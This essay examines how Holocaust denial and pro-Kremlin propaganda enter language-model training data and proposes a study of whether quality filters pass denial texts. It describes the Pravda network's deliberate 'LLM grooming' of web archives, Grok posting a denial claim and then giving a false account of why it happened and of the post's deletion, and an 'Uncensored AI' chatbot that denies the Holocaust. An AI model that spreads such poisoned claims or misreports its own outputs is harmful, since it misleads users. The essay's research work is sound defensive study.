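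A search of the full text would reveal more. The index that Altemir Mariñas and colleagues made covers more than half of the Apertus training data and finds approximate as well as exact matches, which would help with old printed texts, where scanning errors can prevent an exact match. They searched it for slurs, obscenities and 17 chemical terms, including hydrogen cyanide, the poison in Zyklon B. Someone could also search the index for distinctive sentences from Leuchter's report, but a person would still have to read the results, because a page that quotes Leuchter may be refuting him.

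### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

The best-traced case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites whose operators have used AI tools to publish millions of items. Researchers tracking the network think it is aimed largely at language models, a tactic the American Sunlight Project calls "LLM grooming". The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, searched the Common Crawl web archive for articles from the network's English-language site. Its April 2026 report, *Pravda in the pipeline*, lists 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

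The operators make the site easy to copy by providing a sitemap, a list of the site's pages that saves a crawler from having to find them through links. DFRLab also thinks Common Crawl's software began to rate the site more highly in late 2024. Links from articles exposing the network could have raised the rating, since Common Crawl counts them like any others.

The 40,000 pages are a very small share of the archive. Even if they all came from one crawl the size of October 2026's, they would make up about one in 54,000 of its pages. DFRLab still expects them to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, because they concentrate on a few topics. The worry is reasonable, but nobody can test it on a model whose training data ended before the pages appeared.

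### Completing known articles

Developers discard most of Common Crawl, so finding a page there does not show that any model was trained on it. DFRLab therefore tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta. A base model has gone through pretraining but not the later training that turns it into a chatbot, so it continues whatever text it receives. DFRLab gave it the opening of a known article and compared its continuation with the original.

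A long exact match is very unlikely to be luck. Suppose a model that had never seen an article had a one in two chance of guessing each next word, which is generous. Its chance of getting 50 words in a row right would be:

0.5^50 ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁶

That is about one in a quadrillion. DFRLab got these results:

| Material | In Common Crawl | Llama's continuation |
|---|---|---|
| RT article with false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost word for word |
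| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | No match |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Pages without their text | No match |
| Press release on a Glassbridge site | Readable text | Almost word for word |
| Pravda network, English site | About 40,000 pages | Mostly too recent to test |

The Glassbridge articles stayed out because their text appears only after a browser runs a program on the page. Common Crawl's software does not run such programs, so it saved the pages without the article text. The press releases on the same sites were ordinary text. The one in the table advertised a Chinese state television documentary on the Iraq War.

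The matches are much better evidence than the failures. A match means that the model almost certainly trained on the text, though perhaps on a copy republished by another site. But a model can also train on a text without memorising it, especially if the text appears only once or twice, so a failure doesn't show that the text was left out. DFRLab takes the Doppelgänger result as proof that archiving a page does not guarantee its use in training. That is true in general, but this test can't show which pages Meta's filters removed. DFRLab also doesn't say how many articles it tried, so its examples can't be used to calculate a match rate.

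DFRLab describes LLM training data as "already" compromised. That seems fair for the RT article. For the Pravda network, the audit shows only that the pages are in the archive, because Llama's training data ended in December 2023. DFRLab acknowledges this and adds that the model is about two generations behind current ones.

### "Pravda" pages in a filtered corpus

In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi examined a later stage of the pipeline, NVIDIA's Nemotron dataset, which separates high-quality from low-quality text. He searched it using a list of 306 domains associated with the Pravda network. The high-quality part had 30 matching documents per million and the low-quality part had 2.

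The list probably included ordinary newspapers, so the fifteen-to-one ratio may not mean that the quality filter favoured propaganda. *Pravda* means "truth" and is a common newspaper title in Slavic countries. Brandizzi's matches in Common Crawl go back to 2013, a decade before the English Pravda site began, and two thirds of them are in Ukrainian or Slovak. He estimated that only 2.68 percent were "hardcore propaganda", but he left English out of that analysis, so the percentage can't be applied to the Nemotron figures.

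He may simply have measured a quality filter's preference for news articles over other web pages. GPT-4 Omni's labels for FineWeb were consistent with this. Propaganda written as a news story would benefit from that preference like anything else in that form, and a denial essay written as history presumably would too.

### How denial literature differs

Findings about the Pravda network apply only partly to Holocaust denial. The network's operators started recently and publish enormous numbers of short news items. Denial literature is mostly a limited number of books, pamphlets and journal articles, many of them decades old. Deniers can post the same text on many sites, but developers remove duplicates, so extra copies add less to training data than new articles would.

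Denial texts are easier to test because copies of Leuchter's report and the *Journal of Historical Review* were online long before the cutoff for Llama's training data. Researchers could run DFRLab's test on them now, but they would need to choose passages that no critic has quoted at length, because a match might otherwise come from a refutation.

The two subjects also differ in how much accurate text exists about them. DFRLab notes that few outlets outside Russia wrote about the supposed laboratories in Ukraine, which gave RT's false version more weight. Accurate pages about the Holocaust as a whole probably far outnumber pages that deny it.

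That may not hold for narrower questions. Few historians have reason to discuss how much cyanide a brick retains, but deniers have been writing about it since Leuchter. If a user asks in the deniers' own terms, the texts closest to the question could be denial literature and the handful of replies to it, such as Green's. Nobody seems to have measured the proportions, but I expect a model to be weakest on such questions.

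### Which sites block AI crawlers

The supply of accurate text also depends on which publishers allow crawlers to copy their sites. A site's owner can refuse particular crawlers in a file called robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected these files from the million most visited websites and found that 10.6 percent blocked OpenAI's training crawler and 9.5 percent blocked Common Crawl's.

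Reliable news outlets block AI crawlers far more often than unreliable ones. Among 3,668 outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, which Gururangan and colleagues also used, 55.4 percent of those with high factual reporting blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 8.4 percent of those rated mixed and 3.7 percent of those rated low. Some large publishers, including Le Monde and the Wall Street Journal, give OpenAI access under licensing agreements but block other AI companies. Developers who rely on public crawls have no such agreements.

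The effect on training data is harder to determine. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb and found that the share of text from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent. They also report that the share from hyperpartisan sites rose, but their figures for the rise vary widely. One passage gives a rise from 27.7 to 31.0 percent, an increase of about 12 percent. Another, covering a different period, gives increases of 54.6 percent for left-wing sites and 43.5 percent for right-wing ones.

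The researchers also use "hyperpartisan" loosely. For part of the study, a site counts as hyperpartisan if far more registered Democrats than Republicans had shared its links on Twitter, or the reverse. The left-wing group evidently contains some respectable sources, since its typical word pairs include "student" with "Yale" and "grants" with "NIH", the American medical research agency. The researchers do not claim that blocking caused any of these changes.

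They also scored samples of FineWeb with Hugging Face's educational classifier, a quality filter, to see whether the text had got worse. The share scoring 3 or more rose from 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent afterwards. If reliable news was disappearing from the corpus, the scores did not reflect it.

The study does not cover museums, archives or denial sites. Education sites block OpenAI's crawler less often than news sites do (9 percent versus more than 14 percent), so accurate Holocaust history may be less affected than news. People who publish denial want readers and have little reason to block crawlers. Some developers also apply opt-outs to pages that were crawled earlier. The Apertus team removed data from every site that had opted out by January 2025, which is fair to publishers but probably removes more good journalism than bad from the corpus.

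### Grok on the Auschwitz gas chambers

On 17 November 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X, produced a post in French that repeated Leuchter's argument. The post falsely claimed that plans of the Auschwitz crematoria showed facilities for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus, and that the cyanide residues were too small for repeated gassings, "as controversial independent analyses have shown" (translated by The Jewish Chronicle, 2025). According to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*, the post had a million views by that Wednesday.

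Both claims are false. The Auschwitz Memorial told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (*Elon Musk's Grok goes viral for reviving a long-debunked claim about Auschwitz*, 2025) that the plans include undressing rooms, gas chambers with openings for Zyklon B, ventilation systems, and lifts for moving corpses. The SS's complete inventory of the camp's disinfection rooms, drawn up on 30 July 1943, does not include the gas chambers. The Kraków scientists found cyanide residues in the ruins of all five crematoria and none in living quarters that the SS had probably fumigated.

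Three French ministers reported the post, and the Paris prosecutor added it to an existing investigation of X. Police searched the company's Paris offices in February 2026 (Corbet, 2026, *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation over child abuse*). In May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges after Musk failed to appear for questioning (Reuters, 2026, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*). The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) listed nine suspected offences, including denial of crimes against humanity "facilitated" by Grok. Most of the nine concern other matters, such as sexual images and personal data. Musk had called the investigation politically motivated in July 2025, before the Auschwitz post.

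The next day, Grok also generated an explanation in German, which stated that the claim was false, that it resulted from a glitch caused by "unfiltered training data", and that the post had been deleted immediately. But the post was still online on the Wednesday evening, two days after it appeared. Elsewhere, Grok generated a denial that it had ever made the claim. A chatbot has no dependable record of why it produced an earlier answer, so the explanation about training data is no better as evidence than the false statement about the deletion.

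### Uncensored AI

Uncensored AI is a chatbot whose owners advertise "unfiltered information". In June 2026, Thomas and Schumann reported in *Uncensored AI* (2026) on questions they had put to the chatbot for Euronews. Asked whether the Holocaust was real, the chatbot called it a lie and claimed that nobody had found gas chambers at Auschwitz and that Hitler had wanted only to deport the Jews to Madagascar. In fact, the ruins of the gas chambers are still at Auschwitz-Birkenau. Nazi officials drew up a Madagascar plan in 1940 but dropped it, and the regime went on to murder about six million Jews.

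The chatbot's answers were often full of swearing and called doubters "sheep", nothing like the style of the *Journal of Historical Review*. Thomas and Schumann add that the same question sometimes got a more thoughtful reply. They do not identify the underlying model. It could be a standard one with instructions to sound defiant, in which case the answers would reflect those instructions more than the pretraining corpus.

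### Why an answer does not identify its source

A chatbot's answer depends on more than pretraining. Developers train the model further on chosen examples and write instructions that it receives with every question. The model's input also includes the user's question, the conversation so far and, in many chatbots, web search results. A denial claim can enter through any of these.

Grok's 2025 posts about the Holocaust and Hitler have several possible causes. In May, it expressed doubt that six million Jews were killed. A later post blamed an "unauthorised change", which suggests the cause was its instructions. In June, Musk asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in training Grok, and many replied with falsehoods, according to PolitiFact. In July, after Grok had praised Hitler, Musk called it "too compliant to user prompts". Experts told PolitiFact that Grok's training, including how its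 developers tell it to respond, and the material it draws on had probably both contributed to the July posts.

The Auschwitz post appeared in a thread under a post by a convicted French Holocaust denier, in reply to a question about whether the gas chambers were originally for disinfection. Some of its argument could also have come from that thread, and the rest from a live search.

Even if the claim came from pretraining, the model could have learned it from a refutation of Leuchter rather than a denial text.

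A single answer is also only one sample. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that repeating one of its chatbot audits weeks later will probably give different results, because new web pages appear, systems change and users differ. In an experiment reported by Conspiracy Watch, a question about Hamas's actions on 7 October got opposite answers when only the user's name changed.

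An invented example shows how little an answer proves. Suppose a chatbot gives a denial answer 5 times in 100 if its pretraining corpus contained denial texts, and 4 times in 100 if it did not, because searches and leading questions supply the claims anyway. Someone who starts out thinking the two cases equally likely and then sees one denial answer should put the probability that the corpus contained such texts at:

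0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.04) ≈ 0.56

That is barely more than the 50 percent they started with. If a base model with no search and no instructions continues a long passage exactly, that is far stronger evidence, because the rival explanations hardly apply.

The remedy for a chatbot's Holocaust denial depends on the source of the denial. An operator can block a website from the chatbot's searches or rewrite the chatbot's instructions in minutes. DFRLab argues that material learned in pretraining can be removed only by training the model again, though later training can make the model less likely to repeat it. To find the source, developers could ask the same question many times with search switched off, then with different instructions, and see when the denial stops. Outside researchers can do this with open models, and with Apertus they can also search much of the training text.

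## A direct test of whether filters pass denial texts

No published study appears to report how often any quality filter keeps Holocaust denial texts. Researchers could measure this by running denial articles and similar works of genuine history through the same filters and comparing the pass rates. With 200 documents in each group, the difference would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, or more than twice that if most of the documents came from a few websites.

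### The nearest existing work

The closest audit, Nikolaev and Mattheis's *Beyond the pale* (2026), looked for extremist texts in 200,000 random documents from Dolma, a finished open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. Four language models flagged texts that met any of three definitions of extremism, and GPT-4o mini rechecked them. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 of the texts that one model had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed. She judged 10 extremist and 6 hate speech. From this, Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that about one Dolma document in 2,000 is extremist or hateful.

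They had no category for Holocaust denial. Dolma's developers had also already filtered the corpus, and no one can calculate a pass rate from what remains without knowing how much there was before filtering.

Other researchers have used parts of this method. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, sorted 10.3 million websites by what their owners wrote about themselves, ran ten filters on sample pages, and compared removal rates. One widely used set of simple rules removed 19 percent of pages from sites about law and 47 percent from sites about women's fashion. *Gaperon* describes a test in which the developers hid exam questions in a web corpus and recorded how highly four quality classifiers ranked them. Denial articles could replace the exam questions in a similar test.

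### Five groups of documents

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-scholarly denial | Articles from the *Journal of Historical Review*, Leuchter's report |
| Crude denial | Forum posts that make similar false claims with insults |
| Genuine scholarship | Articles from history journals, the Kraków study |
| Refutations that quote denial | Evans's report on Irving, museum pages |
| Ordinary web pages | A random sample from Common Crawl |

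The researchers should pair each pseudo-scholarly article with a piece of genuine scholarship in the same language, of similar length and from the same period. Length and the scanning errors common in older texts both affect some filters' scores. If they scan any texts themselves, the researchers should use the same software for both groups.

A research library could supply both the denial texts and the scholarship they are matched with. *Fast Search with Poor OCR* (2019) describes the Wiener Library's collection in London and Tel Aviv, which includes subscriptions to both Holocaust denial journals and journals about the Holocaust.

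The comparisons would then separate style, topic and truth:

| Comparison | Mostly the same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-scholarly denial with genuine scholarship | Topic, style | Truth |
| Pseudo-scholarly denial with crude denial | Topic, falsehood | Style |
| Genuine scholarship with refutations | Topic, accuracy | Quoted denial |
| Genuine scholarship with formal articles among the ordinary pages | Style | Topic |

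The last comparison uses only part of the ordinary sample because a random web page differs from a history article in both topic and style. Style needs a separate comparison because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz raised educational scores by changing style alone.

The comparison for truth is the hardest to control. Deniers may favour certain phrases or cite one another by name, so a filter could separate the groups by vocabulary rather than accuracy, much as some classifiers identified alternative medicine by the word "homeopathic". Researchers could check for this by changing key facts in accurate articles and scoring both versions. They should use a harmless subject, such as the Great Fire of London, to avoid writing new Holocaust denial.

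### Thresholds in real use

The test should include at least these filters, at the thresholds developers have used:

| Filter | Threshold |
|---|---|
| CCNet's Wikipedia perplexity | Best third or best two thirds of pages |
| GPT-3's reference classifier | Random rule based on the score |
| RedPajama's classifier for pages like those Wikipedia cites | 0.25 |
| DCLM's reference classifier | Top 10 percent of pages |
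| FineWeb-Edu's educational classifier | 3, or 2 for the looser version |

Lucy and colleagues list the settings for the CCNet and RedPajama filters. GPT-3's rule keeps each document with some probability, so its pass rate is the average of those probabilities. The test should also include the accuracy classifier from Edu-QuRating.

Developers do not always use the original cutoff. *FLUX* describes a pipeline that keeps a page if its DCLM score is at least 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, or if a second classifier approves it. This setting kept 27 percent of the text, and the developers chose it because models trained on that text did best on their tests.

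Setting a relative threshold requires many ordinary pages. In a sample of 200, the top 10 percent is only 20 pages, and a few unusual ones would move the cutoff. A sample of 100,000 would give a much more stable cutoff and take fairly little work, because nobody has to label the pages one by one.

The ordinary pages also show whether a filter makes denial a larger or smaller part of the corpus:

share after filtering = share before × (pass rate for denial ÷ pass rate for all pages)

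If a filter kept 55 percent of denial texts and 10 percent of all pages, denial texts' share of the documents would be 5.5 times as large after filtering, though it might still be tiny.

### The margin of error

For two groups with pass rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and with *n* documents each, the 95 percent margin on the difference is:

margin = 1.96 × √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ *n*)

With 200 documents in each group and both pass rates near 55 percent, this gives:

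1.96 × √((0.2475 + 0.2475) ÷ 200) ≈ 0.098

So the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. If 58 percent of the genuine scholarship and 52 percent of the denial texts passed, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 16 points in favour of scholarship to 4 points in favour of denial. Halving the margin to 5 points would take about 760 documents in each group, and there may not be that many suitable denial articles in one language.

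Zhang and colleagues had this problem with a source of deliberately faulty text. About 70 percent of the 158 documents they checked were defective. FineWeb's filters kept 27 documents, of which 85 percent were defective, with a 95 percent interval of 67.5 to 94.1 percent. That interval includes 70 percent, so the filters may not have changed the share of defective documents.

The formula assumes that the documents are independent, which pages from one website are not. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* reports that differences between sites account for 43 to 62 percent of the variation in scores, depending on the classifier. With *m* pages from each site and *r* for the share of variation between sites, the margin grows by this factor:

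√(1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If 200 documents come from 20 sites, ten from each, and *r* is 0.5, the margin widens by a factor of √5.5, or about 2.3, from 10 points to 23. The real factor may be smaller, because the published figures come from sites on all subjects and concern scores, not whether a page passes. Still, denial literature has relatively few publishers and authors, so the researchers should limit how many texts they take from each.

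If an article and its partner tend to pass or fail together, analysing them as pairs narrows the margin slightly. With a correlation of 0.3 between partners, the margin falls from 10 points to about 8.

Testing five filters at two thresholds in four languages requires 40 comparisons, and about two of them would look significant by chance even if no filter treated the groups differently. The researchers should therefore name the main comparison before they score any texts.

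### Long articles and short windows

Because the FineWeb-Edu classifier reads only the first 512 tokens, labellers should mark where each article first denies or minimises the genocide. The researchers can then compare articles that do so within those 512 tokens with articles that do so later.

If 30 percent of the early group passed and 60 percent of the late group did, that would suggest that the classifier responds to denial when it receives it, and that a longer window might help. Equal rates would suggest that a longer window would make little difference. Scoring every 512-token piece separately would also show whether scores drop in the passages that contain the denial.

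### Other languages

Much denial literature is in German or French, and classifiers trained on English can give odd scores to text in other languages. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* reports a median DCLM score of 0.29 for non-English sites and 0.0005 for English ones. At the 0.025 cutoff in *FLUX*, a typical non-English site would pass and a typical English one would fail, regardless of content. In practice, a language filter would normally remove the non-English pages first.

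*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that the FineWeb-Edu classifier had an F1 of 0.48 on Portuguese text at a threshold of 3, compared with 0.77 for a classifier trained on Portuguese. The FineWeb-Edu classifier's precision was 0.45 and its recall 0.50. If these scores are averages over good and bad pages, a classifier that rejected nearly everything would score about the same. A low pass rate for Portuguese denial texts would then be due to the language.

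Researchers should therefore compare denial with scholarship in the same language and use the filters that developers apply to that language. Each language needs its own matched groups, so a test in English, German and French would need 600 denial articles to keep the 10-point margin in each.

### Who labels the texts

Holocaust denial can be hard to recognise, even in short posts. In *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media*, Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026) had a student of antisemitism label 803 Facebook and Telegram posts, and a student of computational linguistics label half of them again. The two students' agreement, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.51 for Holocaust denial and 0.68 for distortion. The student of antisemitism found only 13 denial posts in the whole set, so the figure for denial is very uncertain.

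A language model, gpt-oss 120b, detected denial better than distortion, with F1 scores of 0.64 and 0.40. It found 9 of the 13 denial posts and wrongly flagged 6 others as denial. That is not accurate enough to decide which documents belong in the test, though a model could help find candidates.

Historians of the period would be better labellers. Two of them could independently decide, without seeing any filter's scores, whether an article's main claims amount to denial under the IHRA definition. They would not need to check every footnote to do this.

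Annotators will disagree about some texts. The dataset in *Antisemitic Messages?* (2023) excludes tweets on which its two annotators disagreed. Doing the same here would remove the subtler articles, which may also be the hardest for a filter to classify. It would be better to score the disputed texts as a separate group.

### Holding and publishing the collection

Holocaust denial is a crime in some countries, including Germany and France, but American law does not ban extremist speech as such. Whether researchers may copy or share the texts depends on the country and their purpose, so an international team would need legal advice in each country where it works.

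Specialists may not agree on which texts are illegal. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), three experts judged whether 100 hateful posts could be prosecuted in Italy and the United Kingdom. Their labels differed, and the two who agreed most had agreement scores of 0.59 for Italy and 0.61 for the UK. The posts were about immigrants and women, so the figures may not apply to Holocaust denial, which some countries have a specific law against.

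Nikolaev and Mattheis reprinted the texts that Mattheis had read, and Wiedemann and Wehrend put their labelled posts in an online repository. Publishing several hundred denial articles in either way would create a convenient collection of propaganda, which a crawler could copy into the next training corpus. Publishing each article's score would also show propagandists which texts the filters rate highly.

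The texts could instead stay in a research library with controlled access. Most of these filters run on ordinary processors, so the researchers could do the scoring there and publish the pass rates, the code and the labelling rules. Other teams could apply for access to repeat the work. Outsiders would find the results harder to check, but restricting access to the texts seems worth that drawback.

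### Reading the results

These invented results are for a filter that keeps 10 percent of ordinary pages:

| Pseudo-scholarly denial | Genuine scholarship | Refutations | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 54% | The filter keeps polished denial about as readily as history |
| 5% | 57% | 55% | The filter removes denial and keeps accurate work |
| 5% | 57% | 8% | The filter removes refutations along with denial |
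| 4% | 5% | 5% | The filter keeps little specialist writing of any kind |

The pattern of 55, 57 and 54 percent would show the suspected fault, especially if the filter kept a much smaller share of crude denial texts. With 200 independent documents in each group, the researchers could say that scholarship's advantage over denial was probably no more than about 12 points, but not that the filter treated the two identically. Work by Stranisci and Hardmeier and the study of reliable and unreliable news make such a result plausible, but neither tested denial texts.

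A filter should keep denial texts less often than ordinary pages, and refutations about as often as other scholarship. Only the pattern of 5, 57 and 55 percent meets both conditions. A filter could keep scholarship far more often than denial and still fail the first. If it kept 20 percent of the denial texts and 10 percent of all pages, denial's share of the corpus would double.

A filter with pass rates of 4, 5 and 5 percent would keep out most denial, but not because the denial is false. A developer who later lowered the threshold to get more text could let in denial along with scholarship.
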